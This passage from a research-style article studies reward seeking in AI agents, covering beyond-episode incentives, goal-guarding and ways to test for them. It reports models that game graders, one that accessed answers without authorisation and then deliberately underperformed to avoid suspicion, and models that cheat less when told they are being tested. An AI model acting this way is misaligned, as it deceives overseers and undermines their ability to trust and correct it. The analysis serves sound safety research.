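The same thing happened in a prediction task, where the learner had to guess two random numbers and the best guess for each was zero. Guessing above 0.5 for one of them added at least 0.25 to the expected squared error, but it removed all the variation from the other number in the next round. Learners under ordinary training did not exploit this, while those in large populations under population-based training often did.

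Developers who keep whichever finished agent has the highest year-end profit, as in the previous section, are running a slow outer loop by hand. This selection is usually much weaker than Krueger and colleagues' because it compares the agents once rather than many times. Nobody has shown how much selection is needed to produce the same effect.

### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping* to remove the incentive. Several learners train in separate copies of the environment and move to a different copy after every step. A learner that cooperates still loses half a point, but the next learner to arrive gets the full point it creates, so cooperating improves a rival's position in the ranking and not its own.

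In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the far-sighted behaviour to nearly the level seen with ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten learners ranked after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

A more realistic simulation modeled a news recommender whose only task was to predict clicks. Users became more interested in topics they had seen at the top of the page, and they used the service more or less depending on how much they liked the top article. Over 20 trials with matched random seeds, population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users shifted faster. Swapping the recommenders between groups of users didn't prevent this.

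Krueger and colleagues designed the simulation so that recommendations would change users, so it can't be used to estimate how much real recommenders change theirs. Below about 60% accuracy, recommenders under population-based training changed their users less than ordinary ones with the same accuracy, and only the more accurate ones changed them more. A developer who tests a small, early version of an agent could therefore miss the problem.

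### Reward in this episode or in all of them

The learner in the prisoner's dilemma was a single number, and it only acted as if it cared about later rounds. A language model can reason explicitly about its grader, the program or model that scores its work, and can aim for a high score. How dangerous this is depends on which scores it tries to raise. An *on-episode reward seeker* aims only for reward in the current episode, which will reinforce its current behavior. A *beyond-episode reward seeker* also aims for reward in other episodes, including those of other copies of the model.

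An on-episode reward seeker may cheat on a task, but it has no reason to care whether its developers later withdraw it. So it would probably also cheat in tests, where the developers can notice. A beyond-episode reward seeker loses a great deal if its developers catch it, so it has a reason to behave well until it can safely misbehave. It also has a reason to cooperate with its copies.

Training can discourage the second motive if episodes affect each other. Suppose two copies of a model work on different parts of one codebase, and each earns reward only for its own part. Working alone, each succeeds 70% of the time. If the first spends some of its time documenting its changes, its success rate falls to 65% but the second's rises to 90%. The expected number of working parts rises from 1.4 to 1.55, but the first copy's expected reward falls by 0.05. Training will therefore teach it to stop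 helping. A model that helped because it wanted reward for every copy would lose some of that motive or learn not to act on it.

Developers have a practical reason to reward each part of a project separately, because it is hard to tell from a score for the whole project which copy did good work. Separate rewards discourage an agent from pursuing reward beyond its episode, but they also discourage useful teamwork, such as writing documentation for later copies. A developer who credits an agent for later results, as in the methods for training across episodes, gets the documentation but loses that safeguard.

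Some safety training creates a similar conflict. In one method, a model does a task and then, in a separate episode, earns reward for honestly reporting how it did the task. A model that seeks reward beyond the episode might hide that it cheated so that its developers don't fix the loophole, and it would then score badly for honesty.

If every episode starts from a clean reset and involves only one copy, there is almost no such pressure. The agent cannot help another episode, so both kinds of reward seeker take the same actions and get the same scores, and the update favors neither. A beyond-episode reward seeker might still lose a few points by wasting effort on notes for later copies or by trying to tamper with the grader. Most current training on tasks with checkable answers uses isolated episodes like these.

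Even where the pressure exists, a capable model could either lose the wider motive or keep it and hide it by acting like an on-episode reward seeker during training. Researchers call the second response goal-guarding. Losing the motive seems easier, because the two motives differ only in whose reward counts, so a small change to the model would turn one into the other. Opportunities to help other copies would also come up often, which gives training many chances to correct a model that takes them. On the other hand, a reward seeker already pays close attention to how its overseers work, which is most of what it needs to deceive them. Developers also tend to discard models that misbehave openly, which favors models that hide their motives.

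According to a tentative 2026 estimate, a near-future model that seeks reward has a 55% chance of seeking it only within the current episode, a 20% chance of seeking it beyond the episode without guarding its goals, and a 25% chance of seeking it beyond the episode and guarding its goals. These odds rest on judgement rather than measurement, and they depend heavily on how a model thinks of itself, for which there is little evidence. One model that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat wrote a faulty cheating detector, even though nobody would use it in that episode. This suggests concern for other episodes, but a model trained to cheat may not resemble an ordinary one. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, sometimes expressed concern about a conversation ending, as if it identified with that one conversation.

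### The case that agents don't pursue reward at all

These odds would matter much less if trained agents rarely pursued reward. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens whatever thoughts and actions led to it, and that these usually concern the task. If a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the robot's habits of spotting rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later work out that the button controls its training. But it has never earned reward for thinking about the button, so it has no particular reason to want to press it.

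Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If agents earn reward only by reaching a red object, those that want to reach red objects do as well as those that want reward, so training favors neither. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their main goal.

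Turner's argument is a convincing warning against assuming that an agent wants the reward its developers used to train it, but it is weaker as a prediction about today's language models. Turner limits the argument to policy-gradient methods, because a program that explicitly searches for the highest predicted reward does pursue reward, and acknowledges not having analysed what changes when training starts from a pretrained language model. Turner also describes how an agent could become a reward seeker: if it already makes some decisions by considering what will earn reward, and those decisions succeed, training strengthens that way of thinking. Pretraining exposes a language model to a great deal of text about graders and reinforcement learning, so it can easily start making decisions this way.

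### Evidence from language models

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for reward seeking without relying on what a model writes about its motives. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise. If the model ignores the grader, the two copies should either behave the same way or each follow the leadership's preference.

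They tested early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise, over about 300 attempts per condition:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

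The late version sided with the grader in both directions, so it wasn't simply dishonest. Across 14 coding tests about choices such as quotation mark style, these versions also tended to side with the grader more as training went on, although the trend was stronger in some tests than others. Training gpt-oss-120b, an open model, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

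These results count against the strongest reading of Turner's argument, because the late version's behaviour clearly depended on what it believed the grader wanted. But o3 dates from 2025, and the versions in the experiment lacked the safety training that developers normally add. The documents also made honesty and promises more prominent in general, so the difference between the two copies is more informative than either percentage alone.

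The experiment can't distinguish on-episode from beyond-episode reward seeking. Højmark and colleagues note that a model would follow the grader whether it sought the grader's approval for its own sake or to avoid being retrained. They also describe a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model could have been protecting its score on that task or its chances of being trusted later.

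*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) gives more direct evidence that a model can consider consequences beyond the episode. GLM-5.3, a language model, occasionally considers that its output might become training data. In some cases it reasons that a bad action now could be reinforced, making similar actions more likely later, and takes this into account when deciding what to do. Højmark and Newman call this *update-aware reasoning*. They didn't prompt the model to do it, and the test environments didn't mention training or future models.

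This reasoning concerns later episodes, but not necessarily later reward. GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting its future character, and seemed to believe that its developers would approve of the goals it was protecting. A model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training and so keep those goals. Højmark and Newman think the habit most likely grew out of elaborate reasoning about graders during reinforcement learning. If so, on-episode reward seeking may be a step towards longer-range planning instead of a safe alternative to it. But this is their best guess from reading transcripts, and they describe the behaviour as occasional, so it is too early to say how often other models reason this way or how much it affects their actions.

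### Testing the training method

Before training an expensive agent, a developer can run Krueger and colleagues' button or prisoner's dilemma test on a small learner. The test should include every part of the real training process that could carry information between episodes, such as the update rule, any ranking of agents and any automatic tuning. If the learner gives up reward in one episode for reward in a later one, the training encourages the pursuit of reward beyond a single episode. This is a practical way to find the length of what Carlsmith calls the incentivized episode.

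One run is not enough, since Q-learning failed in only three of five runs. If a method goes wrong in 60% of runs, there is about a 1% chance that five runs will show no failures. If it goes wrong in 10% of runs, the developer needs 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Repeating the test with context swapping then helps show whether the learner was benefiting from its own earlier actions.

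A small learner can show only what the training method rewards. It starts training with no concept of graders or of what counts as itself, so the developer also has to test the finished model.

### Testing the trained model

To find out whose reward a model wants, a developer can offer it chances to help with a later task at some cost to its score on the current one. The cost is essential, because an agent of any kind might help if it loses nothing by doing so. Changing who benefits then separates the likely motives:

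| Later task | Wants to serve the user | On-episode reward seeker | Beyond-episode reward seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user wants it, and a grader will score it | Helps | Doesn't help | Helps |
| The user wants it, but nobody will score it | Helps | Doesn't help | Doesn't help |
| The user has cancelled it, but a grader will still score it | Doesn't help | Doesn't help | Helps |

For example, a coding agent near its time limit could choose between polishing its own work and fixing a file that another copy of the agent will need. The first row alone would not distinguish a helpful agent from one that seeks reward beyond the episode. Real models will probably show mixed behavior, so the developer should compare rates over many attempts rather than look for a perfectly consistent pattern.

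Telling the model in its instructions which tasks a grader will score may not work. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that treated such a statement as a trap, including GPT-5.5, which then wrote the code in the style the user preferred. Training the model on invented documents to change its beliefs is slower but less obvious. They suggest that this technique could also be used to study other tendencies. A developer could train one copy on documents implying that later tasks are scored and another on documents implying that they aren't, then give both the same choices.

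Awareness of testing is already a practical problem, and OpenAI acknowledges that it has influenced the results of alignment tests on current models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7% when its instructions included one more sentence, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed (57% to 53%). This was a quick experiment in one environment designed to tempt the model, and peralice calls it very tentative. The motive is also unclear, since a model might behave better to please the current grader or to protect its future. Either way, a low rate of cheating in an obvious test is weak evidence about how the model behaves elsewhere.

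Developers should therefore test several versions from the same training run, not only the last. An early version may openly show a wider motive that later versions have learned to hide because showing it reduces reward. Højmark and Newman recommend searching training transcripts for update-aware reasoning, and they urge developers to publish any examples they find. Penalising this reasoning could teach the model to hide it, as with other behaviour that a monitor detects.

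It would also help to know which parts of training encourage the motive. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure how much different training pressures make a trait more or less common. If the method works for beyond-episode reward seeking, a developer could test whether shared codebases discourage the motive and whether isolated episodes have no effect on it. Both claims are mostly theoretical for now.

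None of these tests can rule out a model that hides its goals well. Such a model would recognise the choices in the table as a test and act like an agent that wants to serve the user, and it might never write down its reasons. Testing with invented documents is harder to evade, but the documents may change the model's beliefs about the grader in ways the developer didn't intend. A clean result also applies only to the kind of task tested. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model may think about graders in long coding tasks, which resemble its training, but not in ordinary conversation.

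A developer who can't rule out that an agent pursues reward beyond the episode can still make it harder for one episode to benefit another. The developer can clear the agent's notes between tasks, give each copy access only to the files it needs, and monitor messages between copies. These limits also remove some of the useful memory described in earlier sections, so they make the most sense when the agent could do serious harm and gains little from remembering its previous work.
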